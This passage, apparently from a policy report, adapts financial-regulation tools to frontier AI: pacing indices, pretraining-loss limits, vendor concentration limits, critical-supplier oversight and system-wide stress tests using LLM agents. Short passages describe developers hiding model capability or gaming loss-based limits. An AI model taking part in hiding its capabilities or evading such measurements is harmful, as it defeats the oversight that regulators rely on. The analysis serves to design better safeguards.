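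During a surge, developers might have to isolate models more strictly, give them fewer tools, slow down deployment and commission more independent audits. As with the credit gap, officials would decide whether to make these changes, but they would have to respond to the index publicly and give reasons. If a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, officials could tighten the rules immediately.

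Mehta would let requirements relax mainly because rules that visibly loosen during a plateau are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter. Mehta also argues that companies would find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one.

The main input has a flaw, because one developer's advance lowers everyone else's autonomy score. Suppose three developers have models with equal computing power and reach, and autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, for a total of 2.4. The leader then builds an agent that is twice as autonomous. Its score stays at 1, but the others drop to 0.4 and 0.3, and the total falls to 1.7. The main input therefore falls by 29 per cent during the kind of surge it is supposed to detect, and the two faster inputs would have to make up for it.

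A single index could also hide a jump in one kind of ability. The BIS allows regulators to apply a buffer to one type of lending, such as mortgages. An AI regulator could likewise tighten only the rules on hacking if models suddenly improved at it.

### A trend without a cycle

Regulators can release the buffer when a credit boom ends, but AI capability may keep rising. Mehta replies that the cycle is in the speed of progress, which can vary even if capability never falls.

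When the pace of AI progress has changed, it has mostly increased. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one score. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, the best score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and the pace was roughly constant before and after that change. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025.

The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss changed more sharply. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

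This could still be a temporary boom. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out, and the index could relax. But if AI is speeding up its own development, progress may not slow.

An index of speed also needs a normal speed to compare with, and Mehta does not propose one. Suppose a capability score rises by 7 points a year until year 4 and by 14 points a year from then on.

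| Year | Points gained | Excess over a fixed norm of 7 | Average of the previous three years | Excess over that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 7 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

The stricter requirements become permanent if the norm is fixed but disappear by year 7 if it is a moving average, even though AI is still advancing twice as fast as before and the models are much more capable.

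The two kinds of release also have different purposes. Bank regulators release the buffer during a crisis so that banks can use the capital to absorb losses. If AI models were causing accidents across the industry, cutting back on audits and isolation would be the wrong response.

One proposal does include something like a crisis release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would make developers register each new model with an auditor and then wait before using it internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could end a model's wait early so that it could be used to counter another model that was already doing damage.

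Requirements could also relax because safety had improved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This approach is closer to the credit gap, which compares debt with the economy that has to repay it. The proposal would also work without a plateau, but someone would have to define the milestones, and there is no agreed measure of how well people can monitor an AI system.

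### Too little data, too late

Credit booms usually build over years, so regulators can work with quarterly data and give banks a year's notice. Mehta would measure AI progress over periods of a few weeks to a few quarters, and concedes that this leaves less time for judgement.

A window of a few weeks also leaves very little data. OpenAI's series covers 13 models in about four years, or roughly one every four months, so such a window would often contain no new model. The break in the series came in February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the figures until November. Compulsory reporting would shorten that delay but would not improve the tests. The research group METR, which published the analysis of OpenAI's series, has found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

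### Racing, concealment and backlogs

If a developer knows that new restrictions will follow the next big advance, it may rush out a model before they take effect or hide how capable the model is. Mehta acknowledges this danger and suggests tightening restrictions gradually, backed by audits and penalties. Averaging the data over a period would also help, but a longer average responds more slowly to a real surge.

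Companies could also game the measurements. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its pretraining loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

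A company can also stay within a limit on pretraining while improving its models in other ways. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Relaxing a limit can cause a surge. Researchers keep finding better training methods while the limit is in force, and companies can use them all at once when regulators lift it. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be worth having, because it would provide more time and regulators could lift it gradually.

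### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow AI development across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

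The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying Anthropic's pretraining run from November to January postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The key assumption is that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

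The group expects more from a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the wait.

| Restriction | Median delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
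| 60–90-day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with a slightly older model. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

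The estimate of two to three days is therefore low largely because Anthropic restricted so little of its work. A pause also gains less time when one company acts alone. Suppose one company would build a dangerous model on 1 June and its closest rival would build one on 1 July. If only the leader stops all its work for six weeks, it builds its model on 13 July, but the rival still builds one on 1 July, so the world gains only 30 days. If both have to stop, the world gains the full 42 days and the leader keeps its lead.

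A requirement on all firms would also come with inspections. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal schedule. Outsiders have little way of checking this, whereas a bank regulator can demand a bank's accounts.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies argue that competition puts companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole frontier. Bank regulators have partly solved this problem for the countercyclical buffer. If Germany sets a buffer of 1 per cent, foreign banks in countries that follow the Basel rules must apply it to their German loans, so they cannot undercut German banks by ignoring it. This works because a loan to a German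 company counts as German wherever the lender is based. A country could set similar conditions for foreign models sold to its hospitals, but it could not make a foreign developer delay a training run or stop using a new model in its own research.

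## Limits on shared dependence

The countercyclical buffer deals with risk that builds up over the years. Other tools deal with how risk is spread across firms at any one time. One of the oldest limits how much a bank can lend to a single borrower.

### The 25 per cent limit

The Basel Committee's large-exposures standard limits the amount a bank can have at stake with one borrower or trading partner to 25 per cent of its core capital, which is mainly shares and retained profits. A bank with $40 billion of core capital can lend a carmaker up to $10 billion. If the lender and the borrower are both G-SIBs, the limit is 15 per cent, or $6 billion for this bank. Loans to governments are exempt.

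The standard counts borrowers as one if they have the same owner, so that banks cannot evade the limit by lending to several subsidiaries of one company. It also counts borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail.

The limit caps what one bank may lose to one borrower, but it does not restrict how many banks hold the same kind of asset. Suppose ten banks each have core capital of $10 billion, and each lends $1 billion, or 10 per cent of its capital, to each of 30 property developers. If a property slump costs the banks 40 cents on every dollar they lent, each bank loses $12 billion and all ten are insolvent. The rule on connected borrowers would not normally help, because the developers are separate companies that happen to depend on the same market.

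Sectoral capital requirements address shared dependence more directly. Since September 2022, Swiss banks have had to hold extra capital equal to 2.5 per cent of the risk-weighted value of their mortgages on Swiss homes. A bank with $50 billion of these mortgages and an average risk weight of 40 per cent needs another $500 million. The requirement applies to every bank that holds these mortgages, even if none of its loans is large.

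A sectoral requirement still does not cap the shared exposure. It also works only if the regulator picks the right asset in advance. In 2006, the regulator would have had to identify the American mortgages underlying AAA securities.

### Ten firms, three vendors and one cloud

A cap on each firm's use of an AI vendor would have the same gap. Suppose a regulator bars firms from sending more than 50 per cent of their important AI work to one vendor. Ten firms each send 50 per cent to vendor A, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to C, so they all comply. But B and C both use adapted versions of the same open model, and all three vendors run on the same cloud.

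The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures how much a market depends on a few suppliers. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, so shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The index is close to 0 if there are many tiny suppliers and 1 if there is only one. It is also the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of work depend on the same supplier. American competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

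| Layer | Shares of the ten firms' work | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 |
| Base model | 50%, 50% | 0.50 |
| Cloud provider | 100% | 1.00 |

The regulator could copy the Basel rule on connected borrowers and count vendors as one if they share a base model or a cloud. All ten firms would then break the limit. But they might struggle to comply because the cloud market is concentrated. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the three largest cloud providers serve more than 80 per cent of the financial firms surveyed.

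The index also leaves out how the work is divided among firms. It would still be 0.38 if five of the firms used only A, three used only B and two used only C. Either way, an outage at A stops half of all the work, but the number of firms that have to close depends on how much of its work each can do without.

| If vendor A goes down | Firms that close if each can manage without 60% of its AI work | Firms that close if each can manage without only 40% |
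|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses all three vendors | 0 | 10 |
| Each firm uses one vendor | 5 | 5 |

A cap on each firm moves the industry from the bottom row to the top row. This is an improvement if firms can run on half their AI. If they can't, they now all close on the same day, which is the same problem Wagner's diversified banks had.

### The data a regulator would need

To calculate the index for an essential service, a regulator would need to know which vendors each firm uses, how much work each vendor does, and which models and clouds the vendors rely on. It would also have to decide how to measure that work, because a model that approves a thousand mortgages may matter more than one that drafts a million emails.

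Existing surveys don't provide the market shares needed to calculate the index. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44 per cent of the model providers. Even if the 73 per cent were a true market share, the index could range from about 0.18 to 0.53, depending on how the top three divided it. The Cambridge survey found that 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These figures can't serve as market shares because many firms use several developers, which brings the total to 183 per cent.

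Firms may not know the answers. A newer survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator, found that outside suppliers provided the AI in 53 per cent of the systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems built in-house (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Most relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. A regulator would therefore have to question vendors as well as their customers.

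The EU already collects some of this information. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, the register must also include important subcontractors, so it could reveal that three vendors use the same cloud.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, including the securities markets authority ESMA, used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The authorities considered how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily those customers could replace it. The criteria resemble those for G-SIBs but concern the supplier's customers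 more than its own finances.

The authorities published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 companies. In *DORA* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis groups them into large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and financial technology specialists.

In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. In its guide to the process, it expected each decision to take about six months from the recommendation (HM Treasury (2024)), whereas MetLife's designation took 17 months. It designated four cloud companies in July 2026 and five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, on 17 November (Wraight (2026)).

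| | EU, under DORA | UK, critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Designated | 19 companies on the first list | 9 companies by 17 November 2026 |
| Cloud companies | Include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Others | Include Bloomberg, IBM, SAP, Equinix and Deutsche Telekom | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
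| Overseers | The three EU financial authorities | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA |

Neither the EU's first list nor the British one includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are listed as cloud suppliers. British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to finance, so it would cover the AI models that banks rent through these clouds only if the regulators treated that service as systemic. Financial Institutions News (2026) reported that a committee of British MPs had urged the Treasury to designate both AI and cloud providers.

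A bank that uses ChatGPT to summarise documents can do without it for a day, but a bank whose payments run on Amazon's servers may have to stop making payments if those servers fail. This difference can justify leaving out OpenAI, even though more firms in the Cambridge survey used its models (76 per cent) than Amazon's cloud (46 per cent). The case for designating AI developers will become stronger if banks give models work that nobody else can take over quickly.

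### What designated suppliers have to do

Under DORA, EU overseers can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. The supplier can refuse a recommendation if it explains why. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseers can charge it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using it. A critical supplier based outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary inside it, so that the overseers have a local company to deal with.

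British rules require designated suppliers to manage the risks to their critical services and to communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Suppliers also have to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service, test whether it would survive severe disruption, control changes to it and plan how to end it. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and having a backup plan.

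Some of these duties would suit an AI developer well. The developer could control changes by releasing a model update to a few users first, and could plan for the end of a service by preparing customers for a model's withdrawal. But the British regime is about the resilience of services, so a model that stayed online while giving subtly wrong advice might satisfy many of the rules.

Both regimes try to make a shared supplier less likely to fail, as the G-SIB surcharge does for a large bank, but neither limits how many banks can depend on that supplier. DORA makes each firm consider concentration before it signs an important contract, but the firm can still choose the same cloud provider as everyone else.

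The Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation on AI also focuses on individual firms. It proposes 12 "sound practices", the last two of which cover cyber, technology and third-party risks, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*. The practices are voluntary, and the board did not design them specifically for risks from frontier models, although some would help with those. A bank that follows them should understand its own suppliers better, but it cannot know how many other banks rely on the same ones.

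Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, think financial regulators can handle most of AI's effects by adjusting existing tools such as capital and liquidity requirements. They make an exception for concentrated AI providers and uniform models, which may need "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". They also recommend a review of competition policy, because the cost of building a new model deters rivals and the cost of switching discourages customers from changing providers. More competition could increase the variety of models without forcing anyone to use a particular one, but it would take years, and the new models might share the same weaknesses.

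### The case for requiring variety

Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur, because monitoring afterwards cannot remove the risk of a common shock. Using a variety of models should also slow contagion between agents.

They also argue that an attack on a widely used model can cost the same to develop however many firms use the model, while the reward grows with each firm. Suppose an attack costs $2 million to develop and earns $10,000 from each firm it hits. If 1,000 firms use one model, the attacker makes a profit of $8 million. If the firms are divided equally among five models, an attack on one model earns $2 million, which only covers its cost. This protection disappears if the same attack works on all five.

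Firms will probably not provide enough of this protection voluntarily. A firm that picks the most popular model gets all the benefit of its quality, while other firms bear part of the harm if the choice makes an attack more profitable or helps it spread. Nagaraj and Lee find that this gap between private and public interest grows with the harm one firm can pass on to others, and they see the gap as a reason for regulation.

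Their mathematics supports the recommendation less strongly than it seems to. In their example of irreversible harm, halving the share of agents exposed to a shock cuts expected shortfall from 30.4 to 15.7 per agent. But this assumes that the agents no longer exposed face no other shocks. If they move to another model, the result depends on how that model fails.

| What the other half of the agents use | Expected shortfall per agent |
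|---|---|
| A different model that always fails at the same time | 30.4 |
| A different model with its own, independent 3% chance of a shock | 25.9 |
| Something that never has a shock | 15.7 |

Even with fully independent models, the company gets less than a third of the reduction calculated from the formula. Real models fall between the top two rows because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

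### What variety costs

A rule that requires variety also makes some people use a worse model. Suppose a country's hospitals use AI models to triage a million emergency patients a year. The best model is wrong about 2 per cent of patients and the runner-up about 3 per cent. If the government makes half the hospitals use the runner-up, hospitals will make 5,000 more mistakes a year.

In return, the country is less exposed to a nationwide failure. Suppose each model has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that makes it misjudge another 20 per cent of its patients. If every hospital uses the same model, the fault causes 200,000 mistakes once a century, an average of 2,000 a year. If two models each serve half the patients, each fault causes 100,000 mistakes but faults happen twice as often, so the average is still 2,000. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if mistakes during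 a nationwide failure do at least 3.5 times as much harm as other mistakes. That could be true if no hospital had the staff to treat patients whose condition got worse, but it is a strong assumption.

Using more vendors can protect a service from interruption, but it can also give attackers more ways to reach confidential data. Suppose a bank uses three vendors, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If any one of them can keep the bank's services running, the chance that breaches disable all three in the same year is 0.0008 per cent. But if all three can read the bank's customer records, an attacker needs to breach only one, and the chance of a leak rises from 2 per cent with one vendor to 5.9 per cent with three. The bank can limit this exposure by giving each vendor only part of its data.

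A cap would also burden small firms. A large bank can afford to test and maintain its software on several models, but a small clinic may not have anyone who can do this for even one. The clinic might respond by buying from two resellers of the same model, which would satisfy the cap without adding variety.

Regulators could get part of the benefit with smaller drawbacks by requiring firms that provide essential services to be able to switch suppliers. Form3, one of the British designated suppliers, runs its payment services on several clouds at once so payments can continue if one fails. A hospital could keep a second model on a different cloud and use it for 5 per cent of its patients so staff know it works. If every hospital in the example did this, the weaker model would cause 500 extra mistakes a year instead of 5,000. The second supplier would need enough spare computing power to take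 over if every hospital switched to it on the same day.

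## Stress tests of a whole system

A hospital with a second AI supplier may discover during an outage that its backup is too slow, or that every other hospital is trying to switch to the same backup. Financial regulators use stress tests to look for similar problems. These tests estimate how a firm or system would fare in a severe but plausible scenario.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks could survive the recession, so they distrusted all of them. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent and house prices fell by 22 per cent in 2009, and unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010.

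Each bank estimated how much it would lose on its mortgages, credit cards and other assets over two years, and how much it would earn over the same period. Supervisors checked and adjusted the estimates, then compared each bank's projected capital with a target. For the most strictly defined kind of capital, the target was 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $30 billion of this capital. In the scenario it loses $40 billion and earns $22 billion, leaving $12 billion, or 2.4 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The target is $20 billion, so it has to raise $8 billion. The real totals were much larger.

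| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Losses at the 19 banks over two years | 599 |
| Earnings and reserves available to absorb them | 363 |
| Combined shortfall at ten banks, based on their capital at the end of 2008 | 185 |
| Capital they had found since then | 110 |
| Capital they still had to raise | 75 |

Supervisors published the result for each bank, and the government promised to supply any capital that investors would not. By November, nine of the ten banks had raised enough. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed more public money.

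The test helped to restore confidence even though its scenario was not very severe. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than the 8.9 per cent in the scenario. European supervisors were less successful in July 2010, when their test found a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

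### When firms react to each other

The 2009 test added up 19 separate calculations. The scenario fixed house prices and unemployment in advance, and nothing one bank did could change conditions for another. A test like this can miss a fire sale, because nobody adds up what the banks plan to sell.

The Bank of England tried to capture such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in June 2023. In autumn 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to invest in government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, and the Bank bought £19 billion of bonds to stop the sales from pushing prices down further. Most of the firms involved were not banks, so a bank stress test would have left them out.

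About 50 firms took part in the new exercise, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis shook markets for ten working days. In the first round, each firm worked out how much cash it would need and said what it would sell or borrow to get it. The Bank compared these plans to see whether they were compatible. In the second round, it gave firms a revised scenario that reflected their combined actions and asked them to respond again.

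Some of the plans were incompatible. Many funds expected to borrow from banks through repos, but the banks planned to lend less than the funds wanted. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £3 billion and the banks will lend £20 billion in total. Any one fund could borrow enough if the others didn't need money, but together they are £10 billion short and have to sell assets instead. The Bank also found that so many firms would sell corporate bonds that the market could stop functioning. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had built larger buffers since 2022.

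The exercise had no pass mark. It relied on firms to predict their own behaviour in a crisis, which they may do badly. The final report took 17 months. A second exercise, on private equity and private credit, began in December 2025.

### Working backwards from failure

A stress test can also leave out the scenario that matters. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet in the Federal Reserve's test, but that year's severe scenario assumed falling rates, so it would not have exposed the problem anyway.

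A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators have required banks to run these tests since 2010. In such a test, Silicon Valley Bank would have started with depositors rushing to withdraw their money and looked for events that could frighten them, such as large losses on bonds. Nagaraj and Lee expect reverse tests to matter most for AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

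Suppose a hospital sorts patients with one AI model, has a second as a backup, and employs enough nurses to sort 40 per cent of its usual number of patients by hand. Sorting breaks down only if both models fail when more patients than that arrive. If both models run on the same cloud, a single outage would disable both, and sorting would break down on an ordinary day. The hospital can find this weakness without estimating how likely an outage is.

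### Should banks see the test in advance?

Since 2020 the American test has also set part of each large bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve calculates how far the bank's capital ratio would fall in the scenario, adds a year of planned dividends and requires a buffer of that size, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. The 2026 test assessed 32 banks against a hypothetical recession over two years, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

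Banks complained that they could not plan for a requirement that came from undisclosed models and varied from year to year. Their trade groups sued in December 2024. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for reforms that meet many of their demands. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements.

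The banks' complaint about year-to-year swings in the results had some merit. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve (2025) attributed part of the difference from earlier years to unintended volatility in its own models. Averaging the 2024 and 2025 results would have given a fall of 2.3 points, which implies that the 2024 fall was 2.8 points.

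Michael Barr, the board member who voted against the reforms, used to be in charge of bank supervision. In remarks that the Federal Reserve (2025) released with the original proposal, he predicted that yearly consultations would make the models slow to adapt. He also expected banks to object only to the parts that raised their requirements, so capital would gradually fall. When the board froze the banks' buffers until 2027 to allow time for comments, Barr (2026) said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the existing levels were outdated.

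His most important objection, in American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, is that banks could arrange their assets to pass a known test instead of preparing for a range of dangers. Suppose the published model assumes losses of 10 per cent on one kind of loan and 6 per cent on another. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first to the second cuts its projected loss by $400 million. If the model is wrong and the loans are equally risky, the bank is no safer. If all 32 banks make the same move, they also all become more exposed to the loans whose risk the model underestimates.

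*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the large banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any test since 2020. That could mean that the banks are stronger or that the test is easier. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital and use it to look for weaknesses. The British exercise already works this way. No firm's capital requirement depended on the answers, so firms had less reason to slant their answers.

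### AI agents in simulated markets

Researchers can copy AI agents and observe them in a thousand simulated crises, which regulators can't do with a bank's traders. The first experiments have mostly been on herding, in which investors ignore their own information and copy other people's trades.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the people with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The traders buy or sell an imaginary asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time.

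| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal when herding could never pay | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own signal when herding could sometimes pay | 51% | 97% |
| Did the same thing whatever their signal was | About 20% | 0–9% |

The models herded less than the people, partly because they made a mistake. In one session, sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal ignored the evidence in the other agents' sales. It reasoned that the asset still had a 30 per cent chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30, and bought. When the researchers told the models when herding would be profitable, some did herd, though they passed up most of the opportunities.

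The models' behaviour also depended on details that should not matter. When red stood for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news.

These results provide little evidence about the danger of a shared model, because each agent in the experiment had its own signal. A thousand funds that give the same model the same news could all sell at once without copying each other. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study this case.

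Nagaraj and Lee (the same Lee) add that herding could be rare in calm markets and common in a crisis. In their model, each agent's total loss is its own loss plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average total loss. If agents' own losses average 1, the fleet's average total loss is 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in normal times to 0.6 under stress, that average doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, even if every agent runs on a different AI model. It is unknown whether λ does rise under stress. Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the herding experiment with less time to decide and conflicting signals.

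In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a run on an investment fund. Each AI investor chose whether to withdraw its money or stay invested, and the fund could fail if too many withdrew. One group of investors used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, and the other used language models.

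The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone withdrawing. To see why, suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 2 with a 70 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Staying pays 1.4 on average, but an investor that gets nothing a few times early on may switch to always withdrawing, and then it gets no more results from staying that could correct its low estimate.

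The language models stayed invested when the fund was strong. When it was in middling condition, identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made them act alike. The researchers present this as a remedy for unpredictability, but it helps the fund only if the models all stay.

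The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes other simulations, with up to 1,000 agents, that reproduced bubbles. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings, and concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

### What regulators are testing

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused British financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected the charge, saying the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank also said it would include AI in future stress tests, according to MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system*.

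In June the Bank of England joined the Bundesbank and the BIS in *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which studies language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project should show how AI traders behave together, but the failure of a shared supplier is a different problem. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from November, warns that AI is increasing financial firms' dependence on common technologies and providers.

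Existing cyber exercises come closer to that problem. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attack got past their defences and disrupted the databases of their main systems, and it required 28 to carry out a real recovery test. Like the 2009 stress test, this exercise mainly assessed each bank individually. Also in 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to rehearse the response to a security incident involving AI.

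### A model that must go within a day

Regulators could run an exercise in which a developer finds a dangerous fault in a widely used model and has to withdraw it within 24 hours. Every earlier version has the same fault. The participants would be the developer, its two main competitors, their cloud companies, and a sample of users, including 60 hospitals, 15 banks and 20 other businesses. Health and financial regulators would run the exercise together, because the hospitals and banks would need the same spare computing power.

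In the first round, each user would say which work it would move to another model and how much capacity it would need. The organisers would add up the requests and ask the competitors how much they could supply. In the second round, users would get that answer and revise their plans. Finally, each hospital would use its substitute for a small share of real patients for two hours, with staff checking every decision. This would show whether the withdrawal plans work in practice.

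The organisers should decide what counts as failure before they start. The limits below are only examples.

| What observers measure | Failure |
|---|---|
| Time until every user knows about the withdrawal | More than two hours |
| Urgent payments | Any still unpaid at the end of the day |
| The substitute's mistakes on 1,000 past patients whose outcomes are known | More than 1.5 times as many as the old model made before the fault |
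| Hospitals unable to sort urgent patients | More than one in five in any region at the same time |

The last limit applies to the system, since neighbouring hospitals can take the patients if only a few hospitals fail.

Suppose scaling up the sample gives the requests below, in units of computing capacity, and the two competitors have 25 and 15 units to spare.

| | Requested | Minimum for urgent work | If everyone gets the same share | If hospitals come first, then banks |
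|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 20 | 18 | 11.4 | 20 |
| Banks | 30 | 15 | 17.1 | 20 |
| Other businesses | 20 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 33 | 40 | 40 |

Each group would pass if tested separately, because none needs more than 40 units, but together they need 70. If the competitors share out their capacity equally, the hospitals fail, even though there is enough for all the urgent work. Setting an order of priority solves the problem without new computers. But if the larger competitor built its model on the same base as the faulty one and has to withdraw it too, only 15 units are left, and the hospitals fail whatever the order.

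### Attackers and models that notice the test

Bank supervisors can use past recessions to estimate how many borrowers will default if unemployment reaches 10 per cent. AI has no comparable record, so a test that estimated a developer's losses from a rare fault would be based on guesses. The withdrawal exercise avoids much of this difficulty because it assumes the fault has occurred and measures what happens next.

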